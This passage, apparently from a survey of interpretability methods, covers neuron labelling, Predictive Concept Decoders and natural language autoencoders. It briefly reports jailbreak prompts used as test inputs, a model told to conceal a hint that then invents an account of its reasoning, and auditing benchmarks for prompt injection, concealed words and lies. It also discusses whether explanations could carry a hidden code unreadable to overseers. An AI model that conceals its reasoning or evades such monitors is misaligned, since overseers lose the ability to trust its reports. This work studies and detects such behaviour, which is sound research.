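De Santis and colleagues modified VLG-CBM because the original labels each concept only on images of the classes it was proposed for. A concept detector can therefore learn to recognise a class instead of the concept. When they replaced the bird concepts in the original VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza", it nearly matched the unrestricted classifier at an NCC of about 1.5. So a prediction can depend on only one or two concepts whose names are meaningless. M-CBM did better with its real concepts than with random phrases at NCCs of 3 to 5, but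 from about 10 upwards it did about equally well with both.

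## Putting concept variables into words and predicting from them

A latent explains nothing until a person or program describes what it stands for. Dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They can then check a label by having another model make predictions from it.

### Predicting a unit's activity from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has four steps for each neuron:

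1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and pick out the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these passages and the neuron's activity to GPT-4, the "explainer", which writes a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and some evaluation passages. Acting as the "simulator", it predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activity.

A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score. If the true activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2, predictions of 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1 score 1, although every non-zero prediction is half the true value.

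Most of the scores were low. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, even in a version of the test that deliberately included passages with high activity. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of those were not very interesting. Scores rose slowly with more capable explainers and dropped sharply when the labelled model was larger.

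Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to label than neurons. They alternated between labelling a direction and adjusting it to correlate better with the simulator's predictions, which raised the average score in layer 10 to 0.718. Because the procedure fits the direction to the label, the higher score doesn't show that the network uses these directions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the labelled model and the labelling model are several generations old. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a score of 0.433 for existing labels of sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B, and its own trained explainers could score higher. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the units, passages and simulators all differ.

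### Why a wrong label can score well

The simulation test can't distinguish between properties that occur together in the evaluation passages. If French is the only language in the sample with accented letters, the labels "French" and "accented letters" lead to nearly the same predictions. Adding a Spanish passage would help tell them apart. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring labels could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they are "simply describing a correlation".

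The choice of passages can also hide a label's mistakes. Neurons are inactive on most text, so the usual evaluation used five passages with high activity and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five passages with high activity all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

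To see how common such errors were, they took 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label, and they searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, only 64% of the examples that fit the label activated the neuron, and the label fit only 50% of the examples that activated it. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence.

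The problem is the sampling of passages more than the use of correlation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies two sanity checks to 18 ways of scoring labels. Correlation passes, but scoring on a mixture of top and random passages fails, and so does scoring only on passages with high activity. But *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most studies with human judges use only high-activity passages, which can't reveal that a label is too broad.

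EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". EleutherAI thinks simulation scores are biased towards the broad label.

Generating new text is a more direct way to catch labels that are too broad. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the latent at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), sentences written from the label "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate the latent it was assigned to. The latent actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, so the label was accurate but too broad. The paper promotes a rival labelling method, so its example doesn't show how common the problem is.

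None of these tests measures what the network does with a unit. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or help to count sentences, and OpenAI points out that a label based on the input text fits both. Huang, Geiger and colleagues therefore tested some labels by intervention. For a neuron with a label about years, they could give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's value with its value for a different year. If the neuron alone carried the year, the answer would change to match. They found little or no such effect. But other neurons may carry the same information, so the labels may still correctly describe when each neuron is active.

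### Running a network on labels

Bills and colleagues also proposed a test that puts the simulator's predictions into the network. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

1 − (change in output with predicted activity) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean)

This takes much more computation than a correlation, and Bills and colleagues used it mainly to check that the correlation was a reasonable substitute. It also tests only one neuron at a time, while the rest of the network runs normally.

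Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested a whole dictionary at once. They worked on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M and replaced its MLP sub-layer with a skip transcoder, the combination of sparse dictionary and linear map described earlier. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active per token. After a language model had written a one-sentence label for each latent, they replaced the transcoder's encoder with a procedure based on the labels:

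1. Llama 3 8B receives one label and the text so far. It rates from 0 to 9 how well the last token fits the label, and the prediction is the average rating, weighted by the probability Llama gives to each number.
2. A correction called quantile normalization adjusts the predictions for each latent so that their distribution matches that of its true strengths.
3. The decoder receives the 32 largest predictions in place of the true strengths, and zeros for all the other latents.

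One token requires 32,768 ratings, so the 10,000 test passages required about 327 million. The original model's loss was 3.19. Paulo and Belrose express the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

| What replaces the sub-layer's output | Similar to a Pythia trained on |
|---|---|
| The transcoder's output, with true strengths | 25% of the data |
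| The transcoder's output, with strengths predicted from labels | 10–15% of the data |
| Zeros | about the same as with labels |
| Predictions without quantile normalization | almost no data |

The percentages are rough because Pythia's loss on these passages didn't fall steadily during training. But simulating all the latents from their labels did no better than deleting the sub-layer's output. Deletion is a fairly strong baseline here, since the residual stream still carries everything the other parts of the network have computed. Replacing only some of the latents, starting with the best-labelled ones, was only slightly better than setting the same share to zero, and choosing them at random was worse. Results for a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream were similar.

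Paulo and Belrose blame labels that aren't specific enough. Specificity is the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive, and it averaged around 80%. Because 32,736 latents are inactive on any given token, a specificity of 80% produces about 6,500 false activations alongside at most 32 correct ones. A specificity of 99% would still produce about 330 false activations, and keeping them down to 32 would require 99.9%.

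The same arithmetic explains why a label can score well on an ordinary test and still be useless here. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive examples, a specificity of 80% means 20 false alarms. In running text, the average latent is active on only one token in 1,024, so the same specificity produces about 200 false alarms for each correct activation.

Quantile normalization removes most of the false activations by forcing each latent to be active about as rarely as it should be, but it also removes many correct ones. In one variant, Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the true strengths on the test passages themselves, and this did beat deletion. They expect that calibrating on more text would have a similar effect, but they lacked the resources to test this. The variant also uses how often each latent is active in those passages, which the labels don't provide.

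The experiment can't fully separate the effects of vague labels from those of a weak simulator. A more capable model than Llama 3 8B might rate the same labels more accurately, although no simulator could recover a distinction that the label omits. The result may also overstate how much the labels capture, because Paulo and Belrose describe replacing only the encoder, and some information may have bypassed the labels through the transcoder's linear map.

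### Predictive Concept Decoders

A researcher can also test whether the active latents are enough to predict what the model will do, rather than whether words can reproduce each latent. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder to do this for Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder reads an activation from layer 15, keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts and turns them back into a vector. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights added. It receives the encoder's vectors and a question in English, such as whether the model assumes that the user is a woman.

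The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't just pass on the answer, and its concepts have to be useful for many questions. The decoder has to answer from those concepts because it doesn't receive the original activation.

Training begins with ordinary web text, which needs no labels. Each example is a passage of 48 tokens split into three equal parts. Llama reads the first two parts, and the encoder compresses its activations for the 16 tokens in the middle part into codes. The decoder then predicts each token of the last part from those codes and the tokens before it in that part. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about 78 attributes of users, such as marital status, keeping gender and age for testing.

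By the counting method used earlier, naming 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits. The decoder receives a separate set for each token, so a 16-token segment can have up to 256 active concepts, which is a lot for a person to read. Naming them all takes about 3,100 bits, not counting their strengths.

The training target is the text that actually followed. The researchers also tried matching Llama's predicted probabilities instead, which gave slightly worse results. A concept can therefore be included because it helps predict web text, whether or not Llama uses it.

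#### Scaling with data

The decoder's predictions improved steadily with more training text. The simulation scores of the concepts' labels and the accuracy with which the best single concept identified a user attribute also improved, but levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. When nothing in training prevented it, nearly a third of the concepts had stopped activating by 72 million tokens. Adding a training objective that moves inactive concepts towards current activations kept more than 90% active.

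Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same text had lower label scores at first, but those with 50 active latents overtook the new encoder after about 36 million tokens. Autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's output also levelled off. Huang, Choi and colleagues suspect that predicting outputs may be too easy, and so may teach the encoder less than rebuilding the whole activation does. They used the version trained on 72 million tokens for the remaining experiments.

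#### Comparison with the full activation

The main comparison is with LatentQA, an earlier method in which the same kind of decoder receives the whole activation. After training on at least 36 million tokens, the bottleneck version with 16 concepts performed about as well as LatentQA on questions about gender and age.

Results were mixed on harder tasks. In one, the decoder received activations from a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions, and had to identify the harmful subject. With 16 concepts, it succeeded 50% of the time on a jailbreak that hides the request in a story about a dream, while the other methods stayed below 30%. On a jailbreak that splits the request into three separate words, removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the success rate.

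In another test, Llama received a hint giving the answer to a question about a large prime number, and was told to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked directly how it found the answer, Llama usually made up a clever method. Decoders that received the full activation were best at revealing the hint. Decoders that received 16 concepts revealed it at a noticeable rate only after 72 million tokens of training.

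Where the version with 16 concepts beats LatentQA, the reason is probably its training, since its code can't contain more information about the activation than LatentQA receives. On the jailbreaks, the decoder trained with a bottleneck still did better than LatentQA after the bottleneck was removed, although the two then had the same architecture and had trained on the same data. As with text explanations, the score therefore reflects the decoder as well as the code.

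### Readable labels and useful concepts

Predicting a unit's activity from its label tests how well the label describes the unit. Predicting behaviour from the active concepts tests the code rather than the labels, because the decoder receives only vectors, so shuffling the labels at random would not change any of its answers.

A concept's label can be a poor guide to how the decoder uses the concept. In one of Huang, Choi and colleagues' examples, a user asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances, and an earlier message has indicated that the user is male. The active concepts include one labeled "the token 'Jeff'" and another for the name Luis, though neither name appears in the question. The decoder presumably uses these concepts as signs of maleness, but a person reading the labels would have to guess that. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck model.

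The labels are still useful for checking surprising answers. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 cases, a strongly active concept had a label mentioning legal or formal contexts. The label also mentions "tokens like '.'", so the concept may respond to punctuation, and harmless requests might activate it just as often.

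A second case has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. This is evidence from intervention, which neither the labels nor the decoder can provide.

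Dictionaries can also rank differently on the two tests. When Huang, Choi and colleagues froze an ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder and trained a decoder for it, the decoder answered questions about users poorly. But when they looked up the 16 directions in each dictionary most similar to each of 58 known concepts, such as oceans or denim, the sparse autoencoder's labels were more often directly relevant. They conclude that standard sparse autoencoders may still provide the best dictionary for people to read. Both dictionaries were trained on far less text than the large ones described earlier, so the ranking could change with more data.

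## How natural language autoencoders are trained

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), unlike a Predictive Concept Decoder, uses words as its bottleneck, so changing the words can change the reconstruction.

### One activation's round trip

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, describes three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. Training changes the other two copies, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. In the system of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the activation at the line break in the carrot couplet goes through these steps:

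1. The target model reads the first line, and the researchers record its activation at the line break, about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. They scale this vector to length 1 and multiply it by a fixed constant.
3. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. Normally a language model looks up an embedding for every token before the first layer. Here the scaled activation replaces the placeholder's embedding.
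4. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, choosing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.
5. The reconstructor reads these passages inside another fixed prompt. It has only the target model's layers up to the one in step 1. A learned affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

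Leaving out the later layers makes the reconstructor considerably smaller than the verbalizer. kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection of the released versions, lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion for Gemma 3 27B. For Llama 3.3 70B, the verbalizer has 71 billion and the reconstructor 47 billion.

The constant in step 2 is much larger than the length of a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers that can interpret it. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. As a rule of thumb, they set the constant to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. In informal experiments, a learned affine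 map at this step worked slightly better.

The training loss is the average squared error

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the activation scaled to length 1 and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The average is over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each.

### Regression for one half, reinforcement learning for the other

Training the reconstructor is an ordinary regression problem. The reconstructor receives a finished text and is trained to output the original activation. The squared error changes smoothly with the reconstructor's weights, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to move each weight to reduce the error.

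There is no correct text for the verbalizer to imitate, and the same calculation can't continue back through the text. A small change to a weight might raise the probability of writing "rabbit" from 0.40 to 0.41, but it can't turn "rabbit" into a slightly different word with a slightly lower error. The average reward does change smoothly, however, because it depends on these probabilities. Its gradient is

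∇(average reward) = average of *r*(*z*) × ∇ log *p*(*z*)

where *z* is an explanation, *p*(*z*) is the verbalizer's probability of writing it for this activation, and *r*(*z*) is the negative of the squared error. The average on the right needs only samples, so training can generate explanations, score them with the reconstructor and make the better ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

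For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several explanations of the same activation. If four explanations give squared errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.4. Training makes the explanation with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely, and has little effect on the other two. Comparing explanations of the same activation matters because some activations are harder to describe, so an error of 0.4 may be good for one and poor for another.

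Each training step updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor on the same batch. The reconstructor learns from the latest explanations, and it serves as a fixed scorer for the verbalizer's reward during that step. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, each run on the open model Qwen3-8B had 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight explanations per activation, or about a million explanations in total.

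Each explanation gets a single reward, which doesn't distinguish useful claims from useless ones. If an explanation with four useful claims and one useless one scores above its group's average, training makes all five more likely. A useless claim becomes less likely only through comparison with many other explanations that omit it.

### Starting from summaries

Reinforcement learning works only if some of the sampled explanations are better than others for reasons other than chance. A fresh copy of the target model has never received a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one as the verbalizer, it wrote nonsense and training was unstable, so they begin with supervised training on summaries.

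Passages of text are cut at random points, and the target model's activation is recorded at the last token before each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary of the same text. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude is prompted to summarize each text by listing the four or five features that a language model would be most likely to use in predicting what comes next, with the last one describing the very end of the text. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed before anything else can follow. Claude sees only the text, so its summary is an informed guess about what the activation contains.

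Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They didn't study these biases carefully, but tried to limit them by taking most of the passages from web-like text rather than conversations, where Claude might also guess at an assistant's thoughts. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, lasted through the rest of training. Content can also last, with little effect on the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which an NLA whose starting point favoured implausible claims reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version.

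### Keeping the text readable

The loss does not require the explanation to be in English or to be related in meaning to the activation. A private code may even give a lower loss than English. By the earlier estimates, freely chosen tokens carry about five times as many bits as the same number of English tokens, and more bits allow a lower error if the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn the code together. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose.

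After supervised training, English is the easiest code for the verbalizer to improve, and a penalty discourages it from drifting into another. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, usually the verbalizer as it was before reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* multiplies this divergence by 0.01 in its runs. The penalty keeps the explanations close to the way the summaries were written, including any biases in them, but it doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

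These measures slow the decline in readability but do not stop it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality fell steadily during training. A logarithmic transformation of the reward may be part of the cause. They had introduced it to reduce the influence of a few very large errors in Gemma 3 27B, but scaling the activations to length 1 had made it unnecessary. In informal experiments, removing the transformation slowed training and slightly lowered one measure of usefulness, but the text was much better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

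The verbalizer can also get a good score by quoting the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some explanations repeated sentences from the text, but they point out that an explanation of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full. Even a short quote can score well, though, since the last 12 tokens of the text were enough for an FVE of 0.64 in the experiment described earlier. That experiment tested an NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions. The longest run of tokens that its explanations copied from the text averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA on the same model. This copying didn't worsen its results on other tests, except on one test early in training.

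### How much survives, and at what cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report final FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 and find that FVE grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, adding another 0.1 takes 9,000 more steps. The trend can't continue indefinitely because FVE can't exceed 1.

The model cards *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* and *nla gemma3 27b L41 av* report figures for two released NLAs on text like their training data, which was half conversations and half web pages. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, describes an independent reproduction on a newer model.

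| NLA | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, typical range | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, their example of training cost | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B, model card | – | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, model card | – | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ceselder | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The final scores are similar, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one model or team. We can't tell from them which NLA is best, because the target models and texts differ.

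An FVE of 0.75 is surprisingly high for such short texts. The released verbalizers write 130 tokens on average and at most 150 (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*). By rate-distortion theory, an FVE of 0.75 would take at least 4,096 bits if an activation consisted of 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance, or one bit per number. A text of 150 tokens carries about 450 bits at 3 bits per token, and only 2,340 even if every token is a free choice from GPT-2's vocabulary. No decoder could reach an FVE of 0.75 with so few bits if activations were like this. Real activations must therefore vary much more regularly, so that a few hundred bits are enough to identify most of the variation.

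Training on Gemma 3 27B, from 0.38 to 0.71, took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, excluding the supervised start. Explaining activations also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs use about 500 tokens per explanation, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. They consider anything much longer impractical. A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation with little more than one matrix multiplication.

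Researchers may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the released NLAs to lightly fine-tuned copies of their target models and found a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B.

Shorter explanations would take less time to read, but nobody appears to have published a curve of FVE against explanation length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' longer explanations reach about the same FVE as the released models' 130-token explanations, but the two sets describe different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. Truncating explanations after training wouldn't be a fair test either, because the pair learned to spread information over the full length. A proper curve would require a separate NLA,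 or at least further training, for each length.

### Rewriting the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by rewriting finished explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. They paraphrased some, reordered the passages of others, and translated others into French. These changes would lower FVE sharply if the reconstructor depended on particular words or their order. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

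Two other rewrites reduced FVE substantially, and the reduction may have grown late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Both delete information, so the researchers reasonably don't count the reduction as clear evidence of a hidden code. But the reduction also means that claims a reader would reject as contradictory help the reconstructor. A reader who sees a rabbit mentioned in one passage and a mouse in another learns only that the explanation is inconsistent, but the reconstructor can produce a vector somewhere between the two, which may be closer to the activation than either alone.

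The tests with paraphrases and translations are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they wouldn't detect a code in the content. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned a Korean king whenever the activation had some unrelated property. A careful French translation would still mention the king, and a reconstructor trained alongside this verbalizer could infer the property from that mention. A reconstructor trained separately wouldn't have learned the convention, so comparing the two would help to reveal the code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both kinds of reconstructor.

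### Cycle-consistent activation oracles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. The name comes from machine translation, where translating a sentence into another language and back should return roughly the original. Chalnev's system translates activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B into 128 tokens of text and back.

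Chalnev's training differs mainly in its supervised stage. The verbalizer first learned from about 50,000 examples to answer questions about activations and to predict the tokens around them, instead of imitating summaries. It then went through 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning with four candidate texts per activation and a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions reached about 0.8. Converting this to an FVE requires knowing the average activation. If all vectors have length 1, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a squared error of 0.4. If the average activation is zero, the variance is 1 and the FVE is 0.60. But if the average activation has length 0.6, the variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.64, or about 0.38.

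The text was specific enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* adds that linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Arithmetic problems gave the clearest example of lost information. For problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the text mostly contained numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. The digit presumably accounts for so little of the activation's variance that describing it hardly improves the reward.

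### Choosing which positions to read

Explaining every token of a transcript is wasteful if most of the explanations are irrelevant to the reader's question. Torrielli and colleagues used the released verbalizers for four models to generate about 4.7 million explanations, covering every position in four sets of transcripts. They then used another language model to judge whether each explanation described the threat an auditor would look for, such as an instruction hidden in a document or a word the model was concealing. The share that did was between 1% and 30% in three of the sets and 68% to 86% in the fourth, Tensor Trust.

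The researchers then looked for a low-compute way to pick positions before writing any explanations. They tried 13 signals from the target model, including its uncertainty about the next token, its attention patterns and the size of its activations. A simpler method used only the structure of the chat, meaning whether a token belongs to the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them, and how far along it is. This method beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and transcript set.

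The table shows how often an auditor succeeds by reading explanations at 5% of positions, as a percentage of the success rate from reading them all. The transcripts have median lengths of 74 to 264 positions, so 5% is about 4 to 13 explanations. Success means finding at least one relevant explanation, except in the last column, which requires three.

| Transcripts | Random positions | Chosen by chat structure | Chosen, three needed |
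|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (OpenPromptInjection) | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Concealed words (taboo models) | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Hijacking attempts (Tensor Trust) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Lies (Liars' Bench) | – | 81.3% | – |

On Tensor Trust, selecting positions works no better than choosing them at random. Selection is less effective on Liars' Bench, probably because the evidence of a lie is spread over the whole conversation. The stricter standard matters because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting a claim more when it recurs at several positions, and finding this repetition takes more than 5% of the positions.

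The chat-structure method also had the advantage of learning where to look from labelled explanations of other transcripts in the same set, and within each set the threat is in a fixed part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no such labels. The formatting tokens just before the reply may be a sensible place to start, since they gave relevant explanations more often than the preceding text even on Liars' Bench.

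Another way to save work is to explain the average of several neighbouring activations. With a window of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 157 explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the best width depends on what the reader is looking for. A concealed word appeared mainly in explanations of activations from the start of the reply, so wider windows diluted it. When Qwen3-8B made up a fact, explanations throughout the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal this, and averaging helped until the window became wider than the passage. Using averages for a quarter of the training examples improved results for wide windows in some tests.

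In the same paper, the verbalizer received activations from 28 layers, but the reconstructor still produced only those of layer 24. The verbalizer became better at reporting a concept that the researchers had inserted at layer 12. But the reward still depends only on layer 24, so training doesn't encourage the verbalizer to describe anything in the other layers unless it helps to reconstruct layer 24.

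### Why the scores can't rank text against dictionaries

No published study appears to compare reconstructions from text with those from a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on one layer of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5, but compared how much each helped an auditing program, not how closely each reconstructed the activations. FVEs published in separate studies are a poor substitute for a direct comparison.

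Comparing reconstruction scores across methods can be misleading. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.752 at layer 20. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that sparse autoencoders for a middle layer of the same model family explain 99.96% of the total variance, but 67% of the variance outside the leading principal component. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the NLA's, because the NLA's score is for activations scaled to length 1, which prevents a few enormous vectors from dominating the total, while the sparse autoencoders' scores are for unscaled activations.

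The formula for explained variance also varies. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an "explained variance" for sparse autoencoders that divides the error by the activations' average squared length, without subtracting the mean. If the mean accounts for half of that squared length, a decoder that always outputs the mean scores 0.5 on this measure and 0 on FVE. The choice of baseline affects NLA scores too. The model card *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* warns that a "mean-norm" baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 points. This baseline is probably the average vector rescaled to the length of the activations. Rescaling makes the average a worse guess, which raises the FVE of the same reconstruction. In the example with an average of length 0.6, the error of the guess would rise from 0.64 to 0.8, and the FVE from 0.38 to 0.50.

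A fair comparison must also account for the size of the code and the strength of the decoder. At 3 bits per token, a 130-token explanation carries about 390 bits, roughly half the number needed to specify which 64 of 65,536 latents are active, without their strengths. However, some of those 390 bits come from random sampling. The reconstructor for Gemma 3 27B also uses 19 billion parameters to interpret the explanation, while a dictionary's decoder only adds up fixed vectors.

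Finally, a high FVE may not mean that the network behaves normally with the reconstruction in place, and the FVEs for text are reported without the loss measurements that are routine for dictionaries. In a small experiment that suggests caution, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation of the carrot couplet, then replaced the activation with the new reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, but the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme.

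Researchers could already compare the two methods directly on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, because both models have released NLAs and are covered by the dictionaries in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*. They could run both methods on the same tokens, scale every vector to length 1, and plot the error against the number of bits. They could then insert both kinds of reconstruction into the model and measure the KL divergence at its output.

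## What people and programs can learn from text explanations

A text explanation is useful if it helps a reader learn something that would be harder to learn without it. The reader usually has the text the model was processing, so an explanation that only repeats facts from that text adds little. Tests of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) therefore need a baseline, such as an earlier version of the same NLA, a different tool, or a program that reads only the transcript.

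### Answering questions from the explanation alone

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five prediction tests to check whether explanations become more informative during training. In each test, a grader used the explanation to try to recover a known fact that the activation probably contained, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose for all three Claude models they tried, but some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, a verbalizer that had only learned to imitate summaries reached 83% accuracy on the classification test, and reinforcement learning raised this to 86%.

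The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, although it reconstructed activations less accurately than the NLAs for the two smaller models. A higher FVE therefore doesn't guarantee more useful explanations when the target models differ. The researchers expect that a language model with access to the original text would do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an explanation is better than the text itself.

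Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran similar tests on four NLAs released by Anthropic. Their judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received an explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the source text. In the continuation test, it had to pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates. In the behaviour test, it had to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The behaviour score is an F1 score averaged over the three outcomes.

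| Target model | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% |

Some of these questions may require little more than knowing the topic. To test for finer detail, Lek and colleagues paired each explanation with one from a closely related text that had a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ only in who lent the book to whom. Before reinforcement learning, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between about 3 and 11, depending on the model. This gain is clearer than the gain in Opus 4.6's classification accuracy. However, the ratio overstates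 how much the right explanation helps compared with having none, because the wrong explanation can point to a wrong answer.

### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any obvious reason to. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted language names in the explanations of five transcripts, each switching to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

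The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining the model without these examples would have tested more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

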